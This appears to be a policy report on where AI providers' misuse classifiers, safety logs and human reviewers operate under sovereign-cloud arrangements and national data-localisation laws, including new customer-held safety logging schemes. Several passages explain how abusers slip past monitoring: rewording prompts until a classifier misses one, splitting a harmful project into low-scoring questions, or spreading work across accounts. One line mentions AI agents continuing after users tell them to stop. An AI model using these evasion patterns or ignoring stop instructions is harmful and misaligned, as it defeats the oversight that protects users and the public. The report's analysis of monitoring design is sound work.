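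Buyers of an AI service need the information missing from the table, though its absence is not surprising, since the companies' opening statements to the Assembly dealt with ownership, staff and networks. The AWS column is fuller only because AWS also publishes its retention page for Bedrock, its AI service, on the sovereign cloud's documentation site. A notice at the top of the page warns that features may vary by region. The page does not say whether Claude Fable is available in the sovereign cloud, or whether the reviewers there would be the European staff AWS advertises or a team in Seattle.

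According to the page, if a customer wants zero data retention for a Claude model that normally requires a record, AWS forwards the request to Anthropic, which decides whether to grant it. Anthropic may therefore learn who a sensitive customer is, and perhaps why that customer wants secrecy, even if it never sees a prompt.

The French firm would have more control over Guardrails, a set of filters that AWS customers configure themselves. It could adjust what they block to allow for a clinic's questions about overdoses. AWS keeps the configuration in the customer's main region but may run the filters elsewhere in the same geography if the customer turns that option on. Guardrails do not replace the checks that the model's maker requires.

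Updates are difficult to handle in every design, because people who want to misuse a model keep finding new ways past the classifier and its maker has to retrain it. S3NS or Bleu could test an update before installing it, which protects customers against hidden connections to America, but it would be much harder for them to tell what the retrained classifier had started to flag, or why.

An attack on a French customer might first have appeared in Brazil, and the operators of a disconnected European service would neither learn from that case nor be able to warn anyone elsewhere. Microsoft allows for this in its ordinary European service. Brill and Lorimer (2025) wrote in *Microsoft completes landmark EU Data Boundary, offering enhanced data residency and transparency* that "essential data" may leave Europe in limited security cases that need a coordinated global response. A cloud without such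 an exception would be better protected against American courts but somewhat worse at detecting abuse.

### Is a European subsidiary still exposed?

The argument that American courts could reach records in Amazon's European sovereign cloud relies on ownership. Amazon appoints the people who run that cloud, so an American judge could find that Amazon controls the data and fine it for as long as the German operation refused to hand the data over. European law might require those managers to refuse, but the judge would not have to excuse Amazon for that reason.

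American sanctions on Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, are an example of such pressure in another area. Geraud de Lescazes confirmed to the Assembly that Guillou could not open a Gmail account, even for private use.

Defenders of the subsidiary model can point to the narrow warrants, the few known disclosures and the penalties European managers would face for breaking the GDPR. If staff in the United States have no technical access, the parent also needs the cooperation of people outside the court's reach to comply with an order. Some of them might refuse, and the court could do little about it quickly.

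European ownership does not fully protect records from foreign governments. The US Department of Justice says that a foreign company can fall under American jurisdiction if it directs enough business at the United States, and Thales, Orange and Capgemini all have American customers. In 2025 a Canadian judge ordered the French cloud company OVH to give the police data that was stored in Australia and Europe, including France.

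Still, records are more exposed with Amazon than with S3NS. To get a record from S3NS, a prosecutor has to establish jurisdiction over a French company, then show that it controls the data, while the company, which is partly owned by the French state, opposes the request. Jurisdiction over Amazon is already settled. The difference may hardly matter for encrypted files whose keys are held by a separate European company, because Amazon cannot read them. It matters much more for flagged prompts, because the reviewers' employer can be ordered to produce them. The French customer should therefore first ask who employs the reviewers and get the answer in the contract.

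If the French firm kept the safety records itself, the American provider would have none to hand over, but it would have to trust the firm to report misuse.

### What European rules require

EU law does not require a private clinic to use a sovereign cloud. Since September 2025, the Data Act has required cloud providers to take measures against foreign government access to non-personal data held in the EU, if the access would conflict with European law. This might cover a safety score that identifies nobody, which the GDPR does not protect. Early drafts of an EU-wide cloud security certificate went further and required immunity from foreign law for the certificate's highest level, but a 2024 draft dropped the requirement after member states disagreed about it.

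The European Commission has so far relied more on its own purchasing. In October 2025 it published a cloud sovereignty framework for a tender worth up to €180 million. Under the framework, bids are graded from 0 to 4 on each of eight objectives, including legal exposure to foreign states, control over data and AI, and dependence on foreign suppliers. According to Geraud de Lescazes, the Commission chose a consortium that includes S3NS. S3NS is a European company whose service is built on American technology, so the Commission can accept such technology if a European company runs the service.

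In April 2025, the Commission announced the Cloud and AI Development Act, with plans to at least triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years and ensure that a narrow set of highly critical uses could run on secure European clouds. Unlike rules about ownership, more capacity in Europe would also reduce the need to send the Lyon prompt abroad at busy hours.

The Commission also plans to propose revised EU procurement directives by the end of 2026. The French Senate's inquiry has called for the new directives to favour European suppliers in every sector, as American law has long favoured domestic ones. A 2024 law already requires French administrations to protect particularly sensitive data in commercial clouds against access by foreign authorities. A later bill would have extended this requirement to more public contracts, but the Senate's law committee narrowed the bill,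 partly because some local authorities would have struggled with the cost and technical work.

### The cost in models and time

AWS offers more than 200 services and about a hundred AI models on its ordinary cloud, while its sovereign cloud opened with more than 100 services, some of them for AI. S3NS had about thirty services qualified by May 2026, after five years of work, and Google described AI as part of a catalogue that would "soon" be nearly as broad as a large American provider's. These figures will change quickly, but the newest closed models will probably keep arriving late on sovereign clouds, because their makers must agree to let someone else run them and may require their own safety checks.

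In 2019 France set up a national health data platform for medical research and put it on Microsoft's cloud. According to *L'urgence d'agir pour éviter la sortie de route*, the Sénat's summary of its July 2025 inquiry report, a French alternative seemed to meet the security requirements but cost more and would have taken five to eight months longer. The ministry had said that only Microsoft met all its needs. The arrangement was supposed to last two years, but the platform was still on Microsoft's cloud after six, and the inquiry expected a move to cost far more than a French host would have cost at the start.

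The firm in Lyon could avoid much of this by downloading a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and running the model on a European cloud. No maker would then require its own staff to review the prompts. The firm would have to run the safety check itself, and might get weaker answers to some medical questions.

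## What do data localisation laws elsewhere require?

No European law requires the clinic in Lyon to keep its prompts in France, so it can weigh the risks and decide for itself. A clinic in Moscow or Shanghai has less choice, because Russian and Chinese law require some data to stay in the country. Deloitte's *Regulations on Promoting and Regulating the Cross-border Data Flow* (2024) reports that 62 countries and regions had localisation requirements or export controls in 2023, up from 35 in 2017. That count seems to include countries that only attach conditions to exports.

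### Four kinds of duty

Localisation laws differ in what they let a company do abroad, and a country can combine several of these duties:

- Keep a copy at home. The company must hold a copy in the country but may make others elsewhere. The classifier can run anywhere, and a reviewer abroad can read the foreign copy. The main effect is that local authorities always have a copy within reach.
- Store only at home. A classifier abroad might still score the text in memory if it keeps nothing, but the safety record has to stay in the country. A reviewer abroad could work only by remote access, which some countries treat as an export.
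- Process only at home. The model, the classifier, the record and in practice the reviewer must all be in the country. The provider cannot send prompts elsewhere at busy hours, so it needs enough local chips for the peak.
- Bar certain foreigners from access. The computers can be almost anywhere, as long as particular people and companies cannot read the data. This mostly affects whom the provider can hire as a reviewer.

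### Russia

Russia adopted Law 242-FZ in July 2014. The government presented it as a way to give citizens more control over their data and as a security measure during the crisis in Ukraine, according to Cooley's *New Russian Law Will Require Personal Data of Russian Citizens to be Processed*. Hunton's *Deadline for Compliance with Russian Localization Law Set for September 1, 2015* reports that companies had to comply from that date, a year earlier than first planned.

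Russia's rule originally required the company collecting the data to record, store and update Russian citizens' data in databases in Russia, until Law 23-FZ replaced that wording on 1 July 2025 (B1, *Law Messenger*). The new text prohibits a company collecting Russians' data from using databases outside Russia for those steps, according to a translation by the law firm Lidings. There are a few exceptions, such as court proceedings and journalism. The duty now also binds companies that process data on somebody else's instructions (Denuo, *Tougher personal data localisation requirements from 1 July 2025*, 2025). In an arrangement like the one in Lyon, that would include the model provider.

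Commentators disagree about how far the prohibition goes. Shine's *Russia to ban overseas storage of personal data starting July 1* reported that all handling of the data must now take place in Russia. Recording Law's online guide, *Russia Data Privacy Laws* (2026), says foreign copies remain lawful if the original collection and the main database are in Russia. The guide is a weak source, but its interpretation fits the text better, because the prohibition applies "when personal data is collected". EPAM Law (2025), a Russian firm, also advises clients to write separate procedures for collecting data and for using or transferring data they already have, which would be pointless if the law treated both alike.

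On the narrower reading, a Moscow clinic's AI assistant could record a prompt in a Russian database and then send a copy to a model abroad, subject to Russia's separate rules on data exports. A foreign chatbot that first recorded the prompt on a foreign server would break the law. A classifier that scores the text in memory may not use a "database".

Storing flagged prompts abroad as a safety record might be lawful only if the same text had already been recorded in Russia. The safety check runs within about a second of collection, so legality could depend on whether a computer in Russia or one abroad saved the text first. The law also protects Russian citizens in particular, and a chat service rarely knows its users' citizenship.

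### China

China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires operators of critical information infrastructure, such as energy, transport and finance networks, to store in China the personal information and "important data" they collect there. An operator with a real business need to send such data abroad must first pass a government security assessment. An amended version of the law took effect on 1 January 2026 (Library of Congress, *China*, 2026). The storage duty is now in Article 39, according to the translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

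The amendment also lets the authorities pursue any conduct abroad that endangers China's cybersecurity, where previously they could pursue only attacks on critical infrastructure. Greenberg Traurig's *China's Amended Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect* warns that this wider power might cover the security of Chinese personal data that companies have already moved abroad, though by February 2026 China had announced no penalties against foreign companies.

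The Personal Information Protection Law, in force since 1 November 2021, extends the requirement to store data in China to any company that handles data on more people than a threshold set by the regulator. DigiChina's *Translation* of the law lists three main ways to export data: the security assessment, a certificate, or a standard contract with the foreign recipient. The exporter also has to tell each person who the recipient is and get their separate consent. A clinic in Shanghai might therefore need consent from the patient who swallowed the tablets before sending their data abroad.

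China relaxed these rules on 22 March 2024, with immediate effect. Hao (2024), in *Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-border Data Flows*, translates the new thresholds, which count people from 1 January each year. For companies that do not run critical infrastructure, they are:

| Data sent abroad | What the company needs |
|---|---|
| Up to 100,000 people, nothing sensitive | No contract, certificate or assessment |
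| 100,000 to 1 million people, nothing sensitive | Standard contract or certificate |
| 1 million people or more, nothing sensitive | Security assessment |
| Sensitive data on fewer than 10,000 people | Standard contract or certificate |
| Sensitive data on 10,000 people or more | Security assessment |

Health data are sensitive, and so are any data on children under 14. A company could therefore send 90,000 people's routine business letters abroad without a filing, but a clinic would need a contract or certificate to send one patient's health data. A general chatbot would be unlikely to stay in the top row, because people mention their illnesses in many kinds of conversations.

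A Chinese exemption covers data that a company really needs to send abroad in an emergency to protect someone's life or health. The question about the tablets might qualify more easily than under the GDPR, since the exemption does not require the patient to be unable to consent. It would cover answering the question, but hardly keeping a flagged copy abroad for two years. The provider also cannot delete everything, because Chinese law requires companies to keep certain network logs for at least six months and to preserve records of banned content.

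Under Article 36 of China's Data Security Law, in force since 1 September 2021, organisations and individuals in the country may not give data stored there to foreign courts or police without official approval, according to DigiChina's *Translation* (2021). An earlier draft applied only when a foreign authority had asked for the data. The final text dropped that condition, so it also covers data offered without a request, as the Chinese law firm Global Law Office (2021) points out. Fines run up to 1 million yuan (about $143,000), or 5 million if the consequences are serious.

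Suppose a provider stores its safety records in Shanghai and finds one that points to a planned attack in Lyon. It would need the Chinese government's approval before its Chinese office could send the record to the French police, even if the user were French, because the rule depends on where the data are stored.

China's 2024 rules let a company send foreign users' data to China for processing and back without an assessment, contract or certificate, as long as nobody adds Chinese personal information or important data during processing. A review centre in China could use this exemption for foreign prompts, but might lose it if reviewers compared the prompts with Chinese users' records.

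### India

In April 2018 the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, issued a rule requiring companies that run payment systems to store full payment details only in India. They may process a payment abroad, but must then delete the foreign copy and return the data to India within one business day or 24 hours, whichever is sooner. For international payments, they may also keep a copy of the domestic part abroad. In 2021 the bank barred Mastercard, American Express and Diners Club from taking new Indian customers because they had not complied. It lifted the Mastercard ban in 2022.

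A payment company's AI assistant could probably use a classifier abroad under this rule. But a safety record containing payment details would be a problem, because abuse logs are ordinarily kept for 30 days, much longer than the one day the rule allows abroad. The company would need an exemption from logging or a provider that kept the log in India.

India's general privacy rules are looser and mostly not yet in force. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* (2025) appeared in the official gazette in November 2025. The provisions on transfers take effect in May 2027 and allow transfers abroad by default, subject to any conditions the government sets on making data available to foreign states.

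India's localisation duty applies only to a "significant data fiduciary", a company that the government designates based on factors such as the volume and sensitivity of the data it handles. Such a company must keep in India any personal data the government specifies on a committee's advice, along with traffic data about the movement of that data. India did not appear to have designated any companies as of late 2025, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *India's new privacy law is here*. If the government specified health data, for instance, a designated company could not send it to a foreign classifier, even one that stored nothing, because the data could not leave India at all. A provider that sent only traffic data to a worldwide monitoring team could also break the rule.

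Zero data retention may be a bigger problem for Indian customers. From May 2027, companies must keep personal data, traffic data and processing logs for at least a year, for purposes that include government demands for information. In an example in the rules, a company must ensure its cloud provider does the same. But OpenAI sells storage in India only to customers whose text it leaves out of its abuse logs. Such a customer would probably have to keep a year of records itself, and the rules do not specify whether that would be enough if the model provider had kept nothing.

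India is also a common place to put reviewers. McDermott Will & Emery writes that many American companies that outsource work to India may be exempt from the privacy law, so a review centre in Bangalore that read only Americans' prompts might avoid most of these duties.

### American data and reviewers in China

The United States long opposed localisation, but since 8 April 2025 a federal rule has restricted who may see large collections of Americans' data. The U.S. Department of Justice's guide to the rule, *Data Security Program* (2025), lists six countries of concern: China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. Audit and due-diligence duties took effect on 6 October 2025.

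The rule applies to "covered persons". These include companies based in the six countries, companies at least half owned by those countries or by other covered persons, the foreign employees of such companies, and foreigners who live mainly in one of the six countries. A Chinese citizen living in Shanghai is covered, but an American citizen living there normally is not. A Chinese citizen who lives in Lyon and works for a French company is not covered either.

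The rule bans selling data to covered persons and restricts hiring them, or using them as suppliers, for work that gives them access to Americans' sensitive data in bulk. Health and financial data count as bulk when they cover more than 10,000 people over a year, and the threshold for biometric data is lower. A popular chatbot could pass the health threshold quickly. Replacing names with codes does not exempt the data.

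An American AI company may still employ reviewers who live in China, but only if it follows federal security requirements, has itself audited and keeps records for ten years. In the rule's example of a supplier, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *28 CFR 202.210* (2025), the American company itself protects the data to reduce the risk that the covered person could see them. That works for a technician who maintains servers, but a safety reviewer has to read the text. The company would first have to remove whatever identified the user, and many flagged conversations make little sense after that. In practice, the rule comes close to banning reviewers in China from reading Americans' prompts. The maximum civil penalty per violation is $368,136 or twice the value of the deal, whichever is greater. Deliberate violations can bring up to 20 years in prison.

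The rule has a large gap. If an American company hires a review firm in, say, Manila, and the firm is not a covered person, the company does not normally have to check whom the firm employs. The firm could give the work to somebody living in China, and the American company would generally not be liable unless it knew about this or had directed it.

The ban can cover AI-generated information as well as prompts. According to Paul Weiss' *DOJ Issues Final Rule*, this applies to information based on bulk identifiers if a covered person could use it to recover those identifiers. A provider that shared AI-written summaries of flagged chats with Chinese researchers would have to consider whether the ban covers those summaries.

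These limits don't protect the Lyon patient, because the rule covers only Americans' data. A provider with a single worldwide review queue might still bar covered persons from the whole queue, since sorting it by nationality would be slow and unreliable.

### Data embassies

In contrast to localisation, a data embassy holds data in a host country under the law of the country they came from. Estonia signed the best-known such agreement with Luxembourg in 2017. Estonia stores copies of essential state registers in a Luxembourg data centre so its government can keep operating if an attack destroys its systems at home. The premises have protection similar to an embassy's, and Luxembourg's authorities may not enter without Estonia's consent.

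Saudi Arabia proposed to extend the data embassy idea to commercial computing. In April 2025, its telecommunications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law for comment, which described three types of hub. A "private hub" would serve a foreign government, much like Estonia's data embassy. In an "extended hub", a company would run a data centre under a foreign country's law, by agreement between the two states. In a "virtual hub", a Saudi provider would serve customers whose content was subject to the law of a designated foreign country, and Saudi courts would help that country's courts enforce their orders.

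There is no clear public example of AI inference under either the Estonian or the Saudi scheme. Estonia's store was designed for backups, and the Saudi proposal depends on other governments signing agreements or accepting the role.

If France did accept, the Lyon firm's prompts could run on Saudi chips under French law, but most of the earlier problems would remain. The EDPB's test for a transfer depends on the country the recipient is in, so sending prompts to a recipient in Saudi Arabia would probably still count as a transfer. An American model provider that controlled the flagged prompts would still have to answer an American warrant. The firm would gain some protection against Saudi authorities, as long as the Saudi government kept the agreement.

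### Local inference in the Emirates

Customers in the United Arab Emirates can get inference within the country, but it is harder to get a promise that the safety check will stay there too. Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Request for Confirmation on Data Residency for Azure OpenAI PTUs*, asked about this for PTUs, which are blocks of reserved computing capacity, on Microsoft's public support forum in November 2025, citing the Emirati central bank's rules. According to the accepted answer, inference would stay in the UAE North data centres, but abuse monitoring and technical logging might send metadata or truncated prompts abroad. Microsoft had given no date for keeping that data in the country.

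The forum answer came from an anonymous account and is not a contract term. It also partly conflicts with Microsoft's Azure documentation, which deserves more weight on where flagged text is stored. But Microsoft doesn't promise where Emirati prompts will be reviewed, so the forum answer could be right that some data leaves the UAE. A bank in Abu Dhabi would need a written answer from Microsoft.

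OpenAI's terms from November 2026 require special approval for the United Arab Emirates, in addition to the monitoring limits that apply in other regions outside the United States. Those limits keep the customer's text out of the abuse logs, which leaves little to localise except flagged images and perhaps safety scores. OpenAI does not say where it keeps the flagged images.

Prompts reach OpenAI encrypted and must be decrypted before the safety check begins. OpenAI commits to having its contractor Cloudflare do this inside the region for its American and European web addresses, but makes no equivalent commitment for the Emirati one. A prompt could in principle travel from Abu Dhabi to another country for decryption and back to be answered.

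### What localisation buys and what it costs

The main argument for localisation is that it makes enforcement easier. If a flagged prompt is stored locally, the country's regulator can inspect it, order its deletion and check whether the classifier treats local users fairly, without asking a foreign court for help. Governments also worry about being cut off from foreign services. New Kerala's *Russia to ban overseas storage of personal data starting July* links Russia's 2025 change to data breaches and to foreign companies' withdrawal of services since 2022.

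The argument for localisation depends a good deal on the government. A store of flagged prompts amounts to a list of people who asked about forbidden things, and localisation puts it within reach of the local police. A Russian journalist may be safer if the record is kept in Virginia, while a French judge under American sanctions would probably prefer to have it kept in Paris.

Much of the evidence on the costs of localisation comes from economic models. In 2014 the European Centre for International Political Economy, a think tank that favours free trade, estimated that localisation and related privacy rules would cut GDP by 0.1% in India, 1.1% in China and 1.7% in Vietnam. The simulations covered laws that countries had passed or proposed, some of which never took effect in that form, and they predate today's AI services.

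For AI, the better evidence of the cost is the saving that Xia and colleagues calculated from pooling chips across regions. A country gives up that saving if it requires processing at home. The 10% surcharges on regional inference understate the cost for a small country, because customers who pay them can use a pool of chips that spans the United States or the EU. Small markets also have fewer models to choose from, as in the Emirates, where OpenAI runs only three. Requiring companies to store only the safety record at home would be far cheaper, though it could still make it harder to spot one attacker working in several countries.

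| Rule and date in force | Kind of duty | Classifier abroad | Safety record abroad | Reviewer abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, Law 242-FZ (2015), tightened July 2025 | First record at home; later copies probably allowed | Probably, after a Russian database has recorded the prompt | Probably, if it is a later copy | Probably, under the export rules |
| China, Cybersecurity Law (2017, amended 2026) and Personal Information Protection Law (2021) | Store at home, for critical infrastructure and large handlers | Only through an export route or exemption | Only through an export route | Only through an export route |
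| China, Data Security Law (September 2021) | No disclosure to foreign courts or police without approval | Not affected | Not affected | May not pass records stored in China to foreign police |
| India, payment data (2018) | Store only at home | Yes, if the foreign copy is gone within a day | No, for payment details | Not settled by the storage rule |
| India, Digital Personal Data Protection Rules (May 2027) | Process only at home, for data the government specifies | No, for those data | No, for those data | No, for those data |
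| United States, bulk data rule (April 2025) | Bars certain foreigners from access | Yes, unless a covered person could see the data | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, but covered persons only under strict conditions |

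## Can misuse be detected without moving or keeping the data?

Localisation rules would be much easier to follow if a provider could check each prompt where it arrived and keep nothing. Inline classifiers already work this way, and they may be enough for a single harmful request. But some misuse shows only when a system compares many requests, which requires keeping some record of them. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic designed ways to keep this record on their customers' own storage, so the firm in Lyon could in principle hold its flagged prompts on a disk in Paris. That largely settles where the record is, but neither company has said clearly where the software that reads it runs.

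### What a single check misses

Suppose a classifier blocks 99.5% of attempts to get a forbidden answer, and a user keeps rewording the question. If each attempt has the same independent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is 1 − 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 78%. Closing the account after ten refusals cuts this to about 5%. These figures are invented and real attempts are not independent, but a provider has to keep some record of refusals to count them.

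Counting doesn't require the text, so in this case the provider could keep the scores and delete the prompts. Other kinds of misuse are harder to detect from scores. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* explains that someone can divide a harmful project into questions that each look like ordinary research. Each question then gets a low score, and the connection between them is in the wording.

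Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives stolen logins as another example. Each of a thief's prompts may be harmless on its own, and the theft shows only because the account is being used differently. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) adds the example of AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, which may keep going after the user has told them to stop.

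Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, says in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that a system cannot detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information. He sees the providers' dispute as being about how much raw text they need in addition to the signals, and who holds it.

### The 2026 sequence

Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required 30-day retention of prompts and answers for its Covered Models, whose abilities it considers risky enough to need extra safeguards. The first were Claude Mythos 5, which only approved partners can use, and Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model with more protection against misuse in hacking and biology. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company added the 5.1 versions on 31 August and the 5.2 versions on 9 November.

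Nothing changed for most customers, because Anthropic already kept their text. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that the rule affected organisations with zero data retention, including those that bought Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. A hospital, for example, could keep zero retention for older models but had to allow retention wherever it wanted to use Fable. On Microsoft's cloud, this meant opening a separate subscription.

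Anthropic's staff cannot read the retained text by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open it, for example after an automated flag, and the company records every access in a log that the reviewers cannot alter. It deletes the text after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it. The exception for flagged text matters to a clinic because its overdose questions are the prompts most likely to be flagged and therefore kept longer.

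On 19 August OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across requests without giving OpenAI's staff access to the text. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted it with Anthropic's data log requirement. In September Anthropic followed with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, designed with more than 100 customers. Eight members of an American financial-sector security group helped define it, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*.

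Both systems are still reaching customers in stages. OpenAI began its rollout to API customers on 22 September, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article by the American consultancy Convective. OpenAI has produced the technical white paper it promised and now refers to it in its documentation. Anthropic planned to start in the autumn.

In the meantime, eligible Anthropic customers can use Fable with zero data retention for their own internal business applications. A firm sells the Lyon assistant to clinics, so it probably doesn't qualify as internal. Anthropic allows some firms to offer this option to eligible business customers of their Claude-based products, but this firm would have to agree terms first.

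### Where each step happens

Suppose the Lyon firm uses OpenAI's system. When the worker asks about the tablets, a classifier checks the exchange as usual. According to Convective, which draws on OpenAI's implementation guide, if the classifier refers the exchange for further analysis or a sampling rule selects it, the software encrypts the prompt and answer and writes them to the firm's own storage on Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud. The record expires after 30 days, and the firm must not set its storage to delete it sooner. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to the record, but no copy.

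An automated system can then examine related exchanges together. If it finds a risk, the firm receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only the alert's category and severity, except in cases of suspected child abuse images. OpenAI can use this information to decide whether to act against the account. The firm can investigate in its own systems and can choose to send OpenAI the text if it wants to appeal.

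Even with a promise of zero retention, therefore, the customer keeps a record for a month. A firm that had told its clinics that nobody stored their prompts would have to correct that statement.

Anthropic's design also lets the customer store the log. Customers decide separately whether to use their own storage, their own encryption keys and fully automated review. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic for stolen credentials and signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons. They send flags to the customer, whose staff decide what to do, so no Anthropic employee needs to read the data. A bank quoted in Anthropic's announcement says, "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection."

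The table compares the two designs with the ordinary way of using Fable through Bedrock.

| | Fable on Bedrock, ordinary terms | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, all options on | Private Safety Processing with zero retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the log sits | AWS, in the region that served the request | Customer's own cloud account | Customer's own cloud account |
| What the log holds | Prompts and answers | Activity data used for monitoring | Exchanges that a classifier refers or a sampling rule picks |
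| Who holds the keys | Not stated | Customer | Customer, if it turns this on |
| Where the analysis runs | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| What the model's maker receives | No text | Not stated | Category and severity of alerts |
| Who reviews flagged text | AWS staff | Customer's staff | Customer's staff |

The fourth row matters most to a European customer. Anthropic gives a hint about it in its section on costs, where it says the safeguards are free but warns that the customer's cloud provider will bill for storage, reads, writes and egress, which is data leaving the provider's network or region. So at least part of the log probably travels to wherever Anthropic's software runs.

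Anthropic says that flags go directly to customers, but does not say whether it also receives them. Its enforcement systems still apply to customers with temporary zero retention, and it could hardly enforce its rules without some signal.

OpenAI can impose "private retention" on particular customers, which uses the same safety system, but OpenAI holds the log. In its August preview, OpenAI described storing data on its own servers under keys that only the customer holds. If all these logs worked that way, OpenAI's exception allowing people to read them when the law requires it would have little effect, because its staff could not decrypt anything. A customer should get a written answer about who holds the keys before relying on private retention.

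### Permission to read a Fable prompt

In its current terms, AWS rules out sharing with Anthropic the text that customers send to Fable 5 through Bedrock. Early reports said this text would go to Anthropic. The confusion is understandable, because one of Bedrock's settings is called "provider_data_share".

The settings, from least to most permissive, are "none", "default", "aws_review" and "provider_data_share", and each includes the permissions of those before it. Every model requires a minimum setting, which for Fable is "aws_review". Customers that chose "provider_data_share" earlier can still use Fable, but AWS now treats it as a legacy setting and says that it does not support sharing data with model makers "today".

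Moving from the top step to "aws_review" therefore does not change who currently reads the text, but it withdraws a permission that AWS might use if its policy changed. A firm that handles patients' details has no reason to leave that permission in place.

A customer can choose a setting for its whole account in a region or for one project. The project's setting applies unless it is "inherit", in which case the project uses the account's setting, or the model's default if the account hasn't chosen one. The Lyon firm could allow review for a tool that writes code and set its medical assistant to "none".

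Only one of Bedrock's two endpoints recognises projects. If the firm's assistant used the other one, AWS would apply the account's setting instead of the project's, and the firm might wrongly believe that it had ruled out human review. If the account were set to "aws_review", every overdose question sent to Fable could then be stored and read.

Zero retention for Fable on Bedrock is available only to customers eligible for Anthropic's new safeguards. For those accounts, AWS adds "none" to the settings the model accepts.

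### What local storage changes in law

Keeping the log in Paris removes the most exposed item, a month of flagged prompts on an American company's disk, from the firm's transfer assessment. An American court could still order OpenAI to hand over its index and alerts, but these contain much less about the patient. OpenAI would also no longer need its own legal ground for keeping a patient's flagged prompt, which was the hardest part of its position under the GDPR's rules on health data.

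If a firm uses software in Virginia to read a log in Paris, it is still transferring the data, even if the software stores nothing and returns only the words "self-harm, high". The firm would need a legal ground for that transfer.

Local storage does not fully protect the data from an American warrant. Anthropic supports storage on Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's clouds, and OpenAI on Amazon's and Microsoft's, so a disk in Paris normally belongs to an American company. Customer-held keys should prevent that company from reading the records, but the AI provider's software has to read them to analyse them. A prosecutor could argue that this gives the provider the practical ability to obtain the text, which is one test of control. The customer's best answer would be that it can withdraw the provider's access at any time, and it should make sure this is true.

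The provider has a stronger claim to be only a processor when the customer holds the record and reviews the flags. The claim is still weak for the signal that OpenAI uses to enforce its own policy. This matters less for the Lyon patient, because a category and a severity on a shared account would seldom identify the patient.

The 30-day minimum creates a small problem if a patient asks for erasure, because the firm may have a contractual duty to keep the record and a legal duty to delete it. Under the GDPR, a company normally has up to a month to answer such a request, so many records would expire in the meantime, but the firm is supposed to act without undue delay.

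The designs are better suited to localisation laws that require data to be stored in the country than to laws that require it to be processed there, because a foreign system may still have to read the log.

### The customer as its own reviewer

Giving the flags to the customer works well when the customer is the victim. A bank whose login has been stolen wants to know, and it can find the person responsible much faster than an outside reviewer in San Francisco could. Banks also have staff who are trained and cleared to read confidential material, and Anthropic says many regulated customers asked to receive the flags themselves.

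Sending alerts to the customer works badly if the customer is the wrongdoer or doesn't care. A company set up to run investment scams would receive the alerts about its own scams. Both schemes reduce this risk by admitting only approved customers. OpenAI also has the alert categories, so it can see when an account keeps producing severe alerts and act.

OpenAI cannot, however, tell what prompted a particular alert. A clinic's question about a swallowed overdose and a request for help planning one could produce the same category and severity. To keep its access, the firm might have to prove that its clinics are treating patients, and the obvious proof is the text of their requests. Sending that text would be formally voluntary, but it would still disclose the patient's details to an American company.

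A small deployer may also be a poor reviewer. The Lyon firm might have a dozen employees, none medically trained, and the developer on call could be the one who opens the alerts. That developer might know the clinic or, in a small town, even the patient. A patient might reasonably prefer a reviewer on another continent who will never meet them. The firm could pass each flag to the clinic instead, but then the worker who typed the prompt might be the one reviewing it.

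Gogia says that zero retention moves the burden of investigation to the customer. The customer needs somebody to read alerts, a procedure for false ones, and rules on who may open the log. It also has to preserve evidence if an alert is serious, because the records expire after 30 days.

Detection is also weak against attackers who spread their work over several companies. OpenAI lists coordination across accounts among the patterns it wants to catch. The system can compare text within one customer's log, but if two companies each hold their own records under their own keys, comparing text between them would require both companies' permission. The provider may then have only categories and severities to compare, and might miss a project divided between the two companies, just as it would miss one divided into low-scoring questions under zero retention today.

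Access is the other difficulty for small firms. Anthropic consulted a quarter of the hundred largest American companies on the design of its system. Smaller firms can apply through the form on Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, but completing it does not guarantee access. The June rule still applies to non-enterprise subscribers who use the Mythos-class models, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* notes that OpenAI's system does not cover its consumer plans. Neither system therefore covers a self-employed nurse in Lyon with a personal subscription, though the patients' data are no less sensitive than a hospital's.

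### Analysis on sealed hardware

If the analysis has to read the text, the provider could still use confidential computing, in which the processor keeps a program and its data in an isolated area of memory that neither the provider's staff nor the machine's owner can read. The customer's software first requests a signed statement from the hardware of which program is running there, a step called attestation. It sends the data only if the statement matches the expected program.

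OpenAI announced on 25 November that it was testing this for inference with a small group of customers, under the name Private Inference. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, reports that the company is adding hardware for a wider release but has given no date. 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026) reports that it had not published a price. OpenAI presents Private Inference and Private Safety Processing as the two parts of one privacy product.

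Legally, this could matter more than changing where the data are stored. European regulators were pessimistic about technical protection when cloud providers need readable data. The case is different when a provider's machine can read the data but its staff cannot, and a firm could argue that an American agency would get nothing useful from such a provider. It is uncertain whether a regulator would agree, because the data still go to a machine that an American company owns, and an agency might order the company to change the program. Attestation should reveal such a change if the customer checks it and has someone who understands the result.

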